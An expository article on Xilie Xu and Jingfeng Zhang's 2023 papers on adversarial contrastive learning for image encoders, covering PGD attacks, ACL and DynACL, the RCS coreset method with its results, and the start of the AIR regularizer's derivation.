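# Jingfeng Zhang and Xilie Xu's work on adversarial contrastive learning

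## Robust pre-training without labels before 2023

Adversarial contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images so that classifiers built on it stay accurate when someone tampers with their input. It combines two older techniques. Contrastive learning uses no labels to train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Adversarial training uses training images that an attack has altered to mislead the network. Anyone who needs a classifier can then train the finished encoder further on a modest set of labelled images.

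In 2023 Xilie Xu, Jingfeng Zhang, Feng Liu, Masashi Sugiyama and Mohan Kankanhalli published two papers on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced RCS, which makes training more efficient by choosing a subset of the images. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced AIR, a loss term meant to make the robustness carry over better to new tasks. Xu and Zhang are equal first authors of both, and Zhang is the corresponding author. Xu was then a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore under Kankanhalli, who had also supervised Zhang's doctorate. Zhang worked at the University of Auckland and at the Japanese institute RIKEN, where Sugiyama led the group, and Liu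 was at the University of Melbourne. Both papers are motivated by safety-critical uses, in which a hospital or a carmaker that builds on someone else's encoder needs it to stay robust on a new task. Zhang gives "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible" machine learning as a long-term goal. The experiments use standard collections of everyday photographs.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model err. In this line of work, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 such numbers, and many small shifts in the right directions can change the network's prediction even though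 a person sees the same picture.

To find those directions, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs. Training pushes a network's loss down by adjusting its weights; PGD holds the weights still and pushes the loss up by adjusting the pixels. One step has this form:

$$x^{(\tau+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(\tau)} + \rho \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell\right)\right)$$

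The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to each pixel value. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, and the attacker uses only this sign, moving each value by a fixed step $\rho$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is more than 8/255 from its original, the limit in both 2023 papers, back to that limit. The attacker repeats the procedure from the new image. The RCS experiments on small images use five steps of 2/255. A pixel value of 100 out of 255 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the fifth step takes it to 110 before the projection returns it to 108.

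Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of images and then updates the model's weights using the altered images. The usual, supervised form needs labels because the attack tries to increase a loss that measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels.

### The contrastive loss, with and without an attack

Contrastive learning supplies a loss that needs no right answer. In SimCLR, the 2020 framework on which this work rests, the trainer makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, mirroring, colour shifts and loss of colour. The encoder should give the two copies of one image similar representations, and copies of different images dissimilar ones. For one copy with representation $z$, its partner $z^+$ and the copies of other images $z^-_m$ (the negatives), the loss is

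$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/t}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/t} + \sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-_m)/t}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the temperature $t$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The full loss $\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}$ adds the same expression with the two copies swapped.

In a batch of two images, each copy has one partner and two negatives. If $t$ is 0.5 and a copy's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative, the numerator is $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$ and each negative adds $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ to the denominator. The fraction is then 6.05/8.49, or 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. An attacker can run PGD on this loss without using labels. If the attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to each negative to 0.5, the copy becomes closer to two unrelated images than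 to its partner. The fraction falls to 1.82/7.26, or 0.25, and the loss rises to about 1.38.

Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) trains on both situations at once. Writing $x^i, x^j$ for the two natural copies and $\tilde{x}^i, \tilde{x}^j$ for their attacked versions, the loss for one image is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ACL}} = (1+\omega)\,\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(\tilde{x}^i,\tilde{x}^j) + (1-\omega)\,\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(x^i,x^j)$$

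The weight $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, and increasing it makes the attacked pair count more and the natural pair count less. At $\omega = 0$ both count equally, and the one-directional example above gives 0.34 + 1.38 = 1.72.

### How researchers measure what the encoder has learned

An encoder can't classify images by itself, so researchers test it by attaching a linear classifier, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers for each class. They then train with labels in one of three ways. Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, on natural images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on attacked images. Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the encoder's weights and trains the whole network on attacked images. Researchers leave out a fourth combination, training the whole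 network on natural images, because it cannot preserve the encoder's robustness, as Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*

The first way takes the least compute and best shows how robust the encoder is, since the classifier is trained without adversarial examples and any robustness must come from the encoder. Full fine-tuning shows this less clearly, because a network can gain a good deal of robustness at that stage even when it starts from random weights.

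Self-task transfer means pre-training and fine-tuning on the same dataset, while cross-task transfer means using different ones. (Fan and colleagues instead use "cross-task" for the step from the contrastive task to classification.) Most of the datasets are small by current standards. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and STL-10 has somewhat larger images, most of them unlabelled, in ten classes. ImageNet-1K is larger, with over a million images in a thousand classes, and Imagenette is a small subset of it.

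Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, so it depends on the attack used. The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, and a random search that doesn't need the network's gradients. AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD. For an ACL encoder after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 52.82% under 20-step PGD and 49.27% under AutoAttack.

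CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C test robustness to common corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. They apply 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to the test images at graded severities. In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues tested an ACL classifier with a standard accuracy of 78.27% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.57% at the mildest severity and 62.78% at the worst.

### ACL and DynACL

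Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, tried three ways of adding attacks to SimCLR: attacking both copies, attacking one, or running an attacked pair alongside a natural pair. The last, which is the loss above with $\omega = 0$, worked best. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it gave 52.82% robust accuracy, compared with 50.12% for attacking both copies alone. The best earlier method of robust pre-training without labels reached 49.83%, and a network without pre-training reached 49.36%. The experiments measured robust accuracy with PGD and did not use AutoAttack.

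The handling of normalization mattered as much as the loss. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales internal signals by running averages, and adversarial images have different averages from natural ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept separate normalization parameters for natural and adversarial images and shared all other weights. With a single set, robust accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from 52.82% to 40.10%. The two sets behave almost like two encoders. With standard linear fine-tuning, the natural set gave 91.02% standard accuracy and 0.20% robust accuracy, while the adversarial set gave 79.76% and 30.31%.

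ACL helped most when labels were scarce. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 30.46% for the strongest semi-supervised method of the time. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the method an extension of SimCLR and mentioned reviewers' doubts about its significance, but recommended acceptance.

ACL remained less robust than supervised adversarial training. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Under AutoAttack with standard linear fine-tuning, ACL scored 37.62% and supervised adversarial training scored 46.23%. They attributed the gap to data augmentation. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation, because otherwise the task is too easy for the encoder to learn anything from it. But a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the picture, and the encoder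 then learns to resist attacks on images quite unlike those in the test set. In the extreme case, crops from a dark corner of a bird photograph and of a cat photograph are both plain black, and no classifier can tell them apart. Using a constant medium strength raised ACL's robust accuracy only to 41.79%.

Their remedy, DynACL, gradually reduces the strength during training. It starts at 1, the full SimCLR alterations, and drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs (passes through the data). By the end of the 1,000-epoch run, little more than mirroring is left. The weight $\omega$ is two thirds of the amount by which the strength has fallen, so it rises during training. It ends near 0.63, where the attacked pair counts about four and a half times as much as the natural one.

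Luo and colleagues report that the schedule alone raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.42 points, from 37.62% to 45.04%, and lowers standard accuracy by about two points. An extended version, DynACL++, reaches 46.46% robust accuracy, a total gain of 8.84 points. It adds a short second stage in which an algorithm sorts the images into clusters and the network trains adversarially with the cluster numbers as labels. DynACL++ slightly outperforms plain supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but scores lower on CIFAR-100, at 20.05% against 23.27%.

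Such comparisons are safest within a single paper, because a difference of a point or two between papers means little. ACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard linear fine-tuning is 37.62% in Luo and colleagues' paper, 39.13% in Fan and colleagues', 37.39% in the AIR paper and 39.19% in the RCS paper. The last two figures differ even though both papers started from the weights that ACL's developers had released.

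### Two problems at the start of 2023

ACL was slow because it attacked every image in every epoch, and each attack step required a full forward and backward pass through the network. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 1,000 epochs and five steps per attack, that makes 250 million attack steps, each on a pair of copies of an image. Xu and colleagues reported that ACL took 42.8 hours to train a ResNet-18, a small network by the field's standards, on one RTX A5000 graphics processor. Supervised adversarial training of the same network took 5.2 hours. AdvCL, Fan and colleagues' 2021 variant with extra copies and cluster labels, was slower still, taking 105.0 hours to ACL's 32.7 in Luo and colleagues' timing. DynACL's schedule added almost no training time, but did not reduce it either. Shortening the attack, as supervised training already did, was an obvious remedy, but training time would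 still grow in proportion to the number of images.

The other problem was that much of the robustness stayed behind when the encoder moved to another dataset. The AIR paper has the clearest baseline figures for ACL, all under AutoAttack:

| Classification task | Pre-training data | Standard linear (%) | Adversarial linear (%) | Adversarial full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 37.39 | 40.61 | 49.42 |
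| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 18.72 | 26.92 | 44.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 15.78 | 17.36 | 24.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 9.98 | 11.09 | 22.67 |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 35.80 | 38.10 | 43.21 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 25.41 | 27.17 | 32.66 |

Pre-training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 halves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the encoder is frozen and the classifier is trained on natural images, even though the two datasets contain similar images of the same size. Full fine-tuning recovers most of that loss. On STL-10 it recovers none, and the gap stays above ten points, probably because STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which leaves less data for relearning the robustness that did not transfer.

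Pre-training with labels did not improve transfer in Fan and colleagues' experiments. An encoder pre-trained with supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 22.26% on STL-10 after standard linear fine-tuning, below ACL's 25.29%. Zou and Liu (2023) proved in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* that the adversarial risk of pre-training sets an upper bound on the average adversarial risk of downstream tasks, but a bound on the average does not rule out a large loss on a single task.

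## Choosing a training subset to cut the cost, February 2023

ACL's training time grows with the number of images, so training on fewer of them saves time. A coreset is a small subset of the training data chosen to represent the whole. By 2023 researchers had used coresets to speed up ordinary training and, where labels were available, adversarial training. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, chose images whose combined loss gradient matches that of the full set. Their method, ACS, made supervised adversarial training two to three times faster but slightly reduced accuracy. But ACS needs labels, and ACL trains without them. In February 2023 Xu and colleagues released robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), which doesn't need labels. NeurIPS later accepted it as a spotlight paper.

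### Measuring robustness without labels

To choose images that make an encoder robust, RCS needs a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on labels. Xu and colleagues use representational divergence, which is how far an attacker can move an image's representation:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]} d\big(h_\theta(x'),\, h_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]$ is the set of all images within the attack limit around $x$. $h_\theta$ is the encoder followed by a projection head, a small extra network used in contrastive training and discarded for later tasks. PGD again searches for the worst $x'$, but now by increasing $d$ instead of the contrastive loss. In the experiments, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

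A low divergence means that attacks hardly change the representation, but the representation can still be useless, since an encoder that gave every image the same output would have a divergence of zero. RCS uses the divergence only to choose images. Training still minimizes the ACL loss, which penalizes that kind of collapse.

The ideal coreset $S^*$ solves a problem with two levels:

$$S^* = \underset{S \subseteq X,\ |S| \le kN}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}\big(U;\, \theta(S)\big), \qquad \theta(S) = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S;\theta)$$

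$X$ is the training set of $N$ images, $k$ is the fraction to keep, and $U$ is a small unlabelled validation set. The inner level of the selection problem trains an encoder on a candidate subset $S$. The outer level measures that encoder's total divergence on $U$ and keeps the subset with the lowest value. Solving this exactly would take a full pre-training run for every candidate, so Xu and colleagues replace the inner run with a single gradient step of size $\eta$ from the current weights $\theta$, giving $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S;\theta)$. The best subset for one step may not be the best over hundreds of epochs, which is a good reason to choose again during training.

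### The algorithm

On CIFAR-10, training starts with 100 epochs on all the images, because the gradients of an untrained network carry little information about which images are useful. The algorithm then selects a subset, trains on it for 20 epochs, selects again, and continues like this until epoch 1,000. With a 20% subset, each selection has four steps:

1. Split the 50,000 images into 98 minibatches of up to 512 and compute the gradient $q_m$ of the ACL loss on each one.
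2. Compute the gradient $q_U$ of the divergence on the validation set.
3. Score every remaining minibatch by $\eta\, q_U^\top q_m$ and add the highest scorer to the coreset.
4. Move a copy of the weights one step along the chosen minibatch's gradient, then go back to step 2 until the coreset holds 19 minibatches.

The score estimates how much the divergence would fall if the network took one training step on that minibatch. Suppose the network had only two weights and $q_U$ were (2, 1). Minibatches with gradients (1, 1), (3, −4) and (−1, 0) would score 3, 2 and −2, leaving out the factor $\eta$. The algorithm would choose the first minibatch, while a step on the third would increase the divergence. The score depends on the gradient's length as well as its alignment with $q_U$, so (3, −4) still scores 2 even though it is almost at right angles to $q_U$.

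A selection takes 98 + 19 = 117 gradient computations, whereas there are roughly $10^{20}$ ways to pick 19 minibatches out of 98. The algorithm reduces the computation further by calculating gradients only for the network's projection head and by attacking with three PGD steps instead of five. Each step is 3.33/255 long instead of 2/255, so the steps still add up to 10/255.

### The optimality guarantee

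Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee for functions that are monotone and submodular, meaning that every addition helps, but helps less the more the set already contains. For these, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible value. Xu and colleagues want to maximize $G(S)$, the negative of the divergence after one step on $S$. They prove a weaker form of submodularity, and only for a proxy:

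$$\hat{G}(S) = G(S) + |S|\,\sigma$$

The proxy adds a fixed bonus $\sigma$ for every image in the subset. All candidate subsets have the same size, so the bonus doesn't change which one is best. In a note to its 2024 summary, *Towards Robust Foundation Models* (ICLR Blogposts), the team acknowledged that the rigorous proof covers the proxy and not $G$ itself.

Xu and colleagues assume bounds on the first and second derivatives of both losses, and use those bounds to define $\sigma$. They make $\sigma$ large enough that adding any image to any subset raises $\hat{G}$ by at least 1 and at most $2\sigma - 1$. From this range, they conclude that greedy selection reaches at least a fraction $1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma-1)}$ of the optimum.

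The same range gives a better guarantee for any subset of the right size, even a random one. Each image adds at least 1, so any $n$ images added to the empty set gain at least $n$ in total. The best subset of that size can gain at most $n(2\sigma-1)$, so every subset of that size reaches at least a fraction $1/(2\sigma-1)$ of the best total gain. This fraction is always larger than the greedy guarantee, because $1 - e^{-x}$ is smaller than $x$ for any positive $x$. If $\sigma$ is 10, the guaranteed fraction is 0.0513 for greedy selection and 0.0526 for any subset.

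Realistic values of $\sigma$ are probably much larger. If $\eta = 0.01$, the coreset has 10,000 images, the validation set has 1,000, and every derivative limit is set to 1 for illustration, then $\sigma$ is above 2,000 and both fractions are about 0.025%. The theorem doesn't show that greedy selection is better than random selection, so the evidence for RCS has to come from experiments.

### Results on CIFAR-10

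The table gives results for a ResNet-18 pre-trained and tested on CIFAR-10, with standard linear fine-tuning and AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report medians.

| Pre-training | Hours | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, all data | 42.8 | 78.87 | 39.19 |
| ACL, random 20% | 11.8 | 72.01 | 29.87 |
| ACL, RCS 20% | 13.0 | 75.96 | 37.21 |
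| ACL, random 5% | 6.5 | 67.45 | 22.96 |
| ACL, RCS 5% | 7.6 | 72.56 | 32.49 |
| ACL, random 20%, 300-epoch warm-up | 18.7 | 73.91 | 31.62 |
| ACL, RCS 20%, 300-epoch warm-up | 19.6 | 78.18 | 39.01 |
| ACL, all data, one-step attack | 21.7 | 86.70 | 0.00 |
| DynACL, all data | 42.9 | 75.39 | 45.05 |
| DynACL, RCS 20% | 13.1 | 75.16 | 44.32 |

With a fifth of the images, RCS takes 30% of the time and loses two points of robust accuracy, which is about the difference between the full-data ACL scores in the two 2023 papers. A random subset saves another 1.2 hours but loses more than nine points. Even with a longer warm-up, which brings training to 18.7 hours, the random run is slightly less robust than RCS with a 5% subset after 7.6 hours. With DynACL, the loss from using RCS is smaller, at 0.73 points, and after adversarial linear fine-tuning the RCS encoder scores slightly higher than the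 full-data one, at 45.75% against 45.65%. RCS also beats random selection when the encoders are transferred to CIFAR-100 or STL-10.

The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Two other distance functions change robust accuracy by at most 0.15 points. How often it selects matters more. Selecting every 10 epochs gives 38.17% in 15.6 hours, and every 50 epochs gives 35.54% in 12.2 hours. (The appendix's text has this the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

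RCS's large advantage over random selection is harder to explain. If the algorithm splits the data at random, any two minibatches of 512 images should contain much the same mix, so choosing one over the other should make little difference. Minibatches of 64 allow a finer choice but raise robust accuracy only to 37.48%. Xu and colleagues report that RCS subsets are statistically closer to the full training set than random ones, and that RCS most often picks cluttered images. Neither observation obviously explains a gap of seven points.

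The experiments also don't include a full-data run shortened to the same compute, which would be a useful comparison. Thirteen hours would be enough for about 300 epochs of ACL on all 50,000 images, with a learning-rate schedule to match. The random baseline may come close to this, because the paper describes it as a replacement for the selection step, which implies a new random subset every 20 epochs. Over 900 epochs, those subsets would cover nearly every image. But the baseline still trains on each subset for 20 epochs in a row and uses a schedule designed for 1,000 epochs, so its results don't establish how well a short full-data run would do.

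Fast adversarial training, a supervised technique from 2020, replaces the repeated attack with a single large step, here 10/255. In ACL, it reduces robust accuracy to zero while raising standard accuracy to 86.70%. The network seems to have learned to handle the single step but nothing stronger. In DynACL, robust accuracy is 1.02%. Each run also takes almost 22 hours, compared with 13 for RCS.

In supervised training, subset selection can be combined with one-step training to save more time. One-step training on CIFAR-10 takes 25 minutes and reaches 41.04% robust accuracy. Using RCS to keep half the data cuts the time to 12 minutes and gives 41.06% robust accuracy, but standard accuracy drops from 86.20% to 83.47%. ACS does about as well as RCS, reaching 40.92% robust accuracy in 12.8 minutes.

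RCS has a clearer speed advantage over ACS when supervised training uses ten-step attacks. With a 20% subset, training takes 131 minutes with RCS and 172 with ACS, compared with 314 on all the data. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD is similar for the two methods, at 50.87% with RCS and 50.80% with ACS, and is 52.11% with all the data. RCS also selects images without using labels.

### ImageNet-1K

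Xu and colleagues describe their ImageNet run as the first efficient use of ACL on the dataset's 1.28 million images. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18, for 200 epochs on four GPUs. RCS kept 5% of the images and selected again every 10 epochs, with a single attack step during selection. They split the data into groups of 100 minibatches and ran the selection within each group so that the gradients would fit into memory.

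The run took 111.8 hours. Xu and colleagues did not run ACL on the full set, which they estimate would take 650.2 hours. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack after transfer to the two CIFAR datasets.

| Pre-training on ImageNet-1K | Hours | CIFAR-10: standard linear / adversarial linear / adversarial full (%) | CIFAR-100: standard linear / adversarial linear / adversarial full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
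| Natural contrastive, all data | 147.4 | 0.01 / 10.00 / 49.71 | 0.01 / 0.06 / 25.11 |
| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 15.89 / 27.14 / 50.12 | 10.50 / 11.93 / 25.46 |
| ACL, RCS 5% | 111.8 | 22.45 / 31.13 / 52.21 | 14.55 / 14.89 / 28.24 |

RCS beats random selection in every column, by 2 to 7 points. It also takes less time than ordinary contrastive learning on the full set, which produces no usable robustness while the encoder stays frozen (the 10.00% on CIFAR-10 is what guessing gives with ten classes). After full fine-tuning, RCS's advantage over ordinary contrastive learning shrinks to about three points. A frozen ImageNet encoder remains far less robust on CIFAR-10 (22.45%) than a small ResNet-18 pre-trained with RCS on CIFAR-10 itself (37.21%).

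Most of the 111.8 hours go into the warm-up. Training on the full data takes 650.2 hours for 200 epochs, or about 3.25 hours per epoch. Twenty warm-up epochs therefore take 65 hours, and the other 180 epochs, on 5% of the data, take 29. The total is 94.3 hours, exactly the reported time of the random run, which leaves 17.5 hours for selection. An even smaller subset would save little, because the run would still take 65 hours if selection took no time and training stopped after the warm-up. These figures assume a warm-up of 20 epochs, which fits the main text, where the suggested warm-up is 10% of the epochs. The appendix lists 200, but that is the length of the whole run and would leave no time for a coreset.

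Without a full-data ACL run, nobody can say how much robustness the subset cost on ImageNet. A full-data run of the same 111.8 hours, about 34 epochs, is missing as well. The nearest substitute is supervised adversarial training, for which Xu and colleagues do have a full-data baseline on ImageNet, with the same network and image size. There they measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| Supervised pre-training | Hours | CIFAR-10: adversarial linear / full (%) | CIFAR-100: adversarial linear / full (%) |
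|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 341.7 | 50.89 / 59.68 | 32.08 / 35.64 |
| Random 5% | 53.6 | 31.58 / 53.53 | 19.69 / 31.03 |
| RCS 5% | 68.6 | 44.44 / 56.87 | 27.95 / 33.74 |
| RCS 20% | 121.9 | 46.88 / 58.13 | 29.01 / 35.91 |

Training on a 5% subset lowers results by 4 to 6.5 points with a frozen encoder and by 2 to 3 points after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where ACL does have a full-data baseline, a 5% subset lowered them by 6.7 points with a frozen encoder. A similar loss is a reasonable guess for ACL on ImageNet, and it would be too large to call "slightly hurting" robustness, as the paper's conclusion does.

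One-step training compares better with RCS in the supervised setting. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on full-size ImageNet images and measured standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier. Supervised adversarial training on all the data scored 93.53% after 286.1 hours, RCS with 5% of the data scored 92.68% after 48.2 hours, and a publicly released one-step model scored 90.91% after only 10.4 hours. The test did not measure robustness, so it is unclear whether RCS's extra hours made its model more robust than the one-step model.

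### Later work on cheaper robust training

*Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) argues that coreset selection needs too much computation to scale to large datasets, and that simpler pruning rules save time but lose accuracy and robustness. It proposes extrapolating importance scores from a small part of the data to the rest. The paper overlooks RCS, describing the gradient matching behind ACS as the only work on adversarial coresets. Its objection about computation applies only partly to RCS, since selection took 16% of the RCS run on ImageNet.

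In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the easy images, whereas RCS tends to select cluttered scenes. They measure how much a model's loss changes when each image is altered slightly, average this over training, and keep the images with the smallest change. Their method, EasyCore, improves adversarial accuracy by up to 5% over existing coreset methods under TRADES, a common form of supervised adversarial training. They treat the score as a property of the dataset rather than of one model, so a trainer could presumably compute it once instead of every 20 epochs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because EasyCore works with supervised training and RCS was designed for contrastive training.

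Other work reduces the computation needed for the attack. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) note that fast adversarial training often loses robustness because it explores too few of the possible attacks. They replace the usual loss with an upper bound on it, and report significantly better robustness when they use this bound in existing fast methods. They work with supervised training, so the failure of one-step attacks in ACL remains unsolved.

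A model provider could also use natural pre-training and leave robustness to adversarial fine-tuning. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), a mainly theoretical paper, reports that this does not improve robustness effectively. The ImageNet results above agree as long as the encoder stays frozen. But with full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the naturally pre-trained encoder comes within 2.5 points of the RCS one. A user with 50,000 labelled images and the compute to retrain the whole network gains much less from robust pre-training than one who can only add a classifier.

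For users who can't retrain the encoder, *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) proposes training a robust pre-processor that cleans the input before it reaches the encoder. This avoids tuning the large model, but every new input must pass through an extra network.

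## Making robust representations independent of style, April 2023

ACL's other weakness is that it loses robustness on new datasets. An encoder that relies on the lighting or backgrounds of its training images will do worse on images where those differ. To address this, Xu and colleagues proposed AIR in April 2023, an extra loss term that penalizes the encoder when its handling of attacked images depends on such features. They derived it from a causal account of how images and labels arise, taken from earlier work on ordinary contrastive learning.

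### Content, style and proxy labels

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, assume that two hidden factors produce every image. Content is what later tasks ask about, and style is everything else. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animals are content, while the background, lighting and camera lens are style. The two factors are independent, so style can change while content stays the same. Changing the style should then leave the probability of each label unchanged:

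$$p^{do(s_i)}(y_t \mid c) = p^{do(s_j)}(y_t \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the content, $y_t$ is the label in some later task $t$, and $do(s)$ means that someone sets the style to $s$ instead of observing it. A representation is invariant to style if the equation still holds when the representation replaces $c$.

Nobody can directly set the style of an existing photograph, so Mitrovic and colleagues treat the image alterations used in contrastive learning, such as cropping and recolouring, as interventions on style. They point out in a footnote that the choice of alterations therefore determines what counts as style. Colour shifts make colour part of style, which is fine for recognising dogs and giraffes but would not work for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

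The labels of later tasks are unknown during pre-training, so the method also needs a proxy label, $y^R$. Mitrovic and colleagues choose one that is a refinement of the later tasks, meaning that it divides the images more finely. Dog and cat breeds are a refinement of "dog or cat". The finest refinement puts every image in a class of its own, and contrastive learning already does this when it matches each copy to its partner. They prove that a representation $z$ that is invariant for the refinement is also invariant for every coarser task. The proof averages over the proxy labels:

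$$p^{do(s)}(y_t \mid z) = \int p(y_t \mid y^R)\, p^{do(s)}(y^R \mid z)\, dy^R$$

A poodle is a dog in any lighting, so the first factor doesn't depend on style. If the second factor doesn't either, the result is also independent of style. The theorem covers only invariance, and neither invariance nor a low representational divergence is enough to make a representation useful.

Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty for style dependence to the contrastive loss. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, its error rate was 4.9 percentage points lower than that of a supervised baseline. Xu and colleagues wanted a similar benefit under adversarial attack.

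### From the causal graph to a loss

In the causal graph that Xu and colleagues draw for ACL, an image $x$ leads to its proxy label along two paths. One is direct, and the other goes through the attacked image $\tilde{x}$, which also depends on the network's weights because the attack uses its gradients. They factor the label's probability along the attacked path:

$$p(y^R \mid x) = p(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, p(y^R \mid \tilde{x})$$

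This requires a Markov condition, namely that the natural image gives no further information about the label once the attacked image is known. But the graph has a direct arrow from $x$ to $y^R$, so it doesn't imply this condition.

The equation also implies that the label is exactly as probable given the attacked image as given the natural one. This is because PGD always produces the same attacked image when the weights, the alteration and the starting point are fixed, so $p(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ is 1. A perfectly robust encoder would have this property, but ACL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 78% to 37% under attack, so the factorization works better as a motivation for the loss than as a derivation of it.

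The next step applies the invariance criterion to the product. Take any two alterations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, and write $P_i$ and $P_j$ for the probabilities when each sets the style. The encoder should satisfy

$$P_i(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, P_i(y^R \mid \tilde{x}) = P_j(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, P_j(y^R \mid \tilde{x})$$

To calculate these probabilities, Xu and colleagues use similarities between representations. Take a batch of $\beta$ images. Let $x_k$ be one of them, $x_k^u$ its copy under alteration $u$ (either $i$ or $j$), and $\tilde{x}_k^u$ the attacked version of that copy. With $h_\theta$ again standing for the encoder and its projection head, and $a$ and $b$ as shorthand for the two probabilities, the formulas are

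$$a_k^u = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_\theta(x_k),\, h_\theta(\tilde{x}_k^u))/t}}{\sum_{m} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_\theta(x_m),\, h_\theta(\tilde{x}_m^u))/t}}, \qquad b_k^u = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_\theta(\tilde{x}_k^u),\, h_\theta(x_k^u))/t}}{\sum_{m} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_\theta(\tilde{x}_m^u),\, h_\theta(x_m^u))/t}}$$

The quantity $a$ stands for $p(y^R \mid \tilde{x})$ and compares the attacked copy with the original image, which is used to approximate the content. The quantity $b$ stands for $p(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ and compares the attacked copy with the same copy before the attack.

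Both formulas are softmaxes, which turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The denominators sum only over matched pairs, each made up of an image and its own attacked copy, so neither formula compares an image with another image's copy. This means $a_k$ is image $k$'s share of the total agreement in the batch, not the probability that a copy belongs to image $k$.

Suppose a batch has two images, whose attacked copies have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to their originals. At a temperature of 0.5, their shares are 0.83 and 0.17. If both similarities are 0.9, or both are 0.1, each share is 0.5. AIR is therefore the same whether the attack barely moves the representations or moves them all equally far. It affects only how evenly the images share the agreement between their different versions, so the ACL loss has to raise the overall level of agreement. The 2024 summary in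 ICLR Blogposts instead describes AIR as aiming to maximize that agreement.

AIR compares the products under the two alterations, using the formula for a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}}(\epsilon) = \sum_{k} a_k^i b_k^i \log \frac{a_k^i b_k^i}{a_k^j b_k^j}$$

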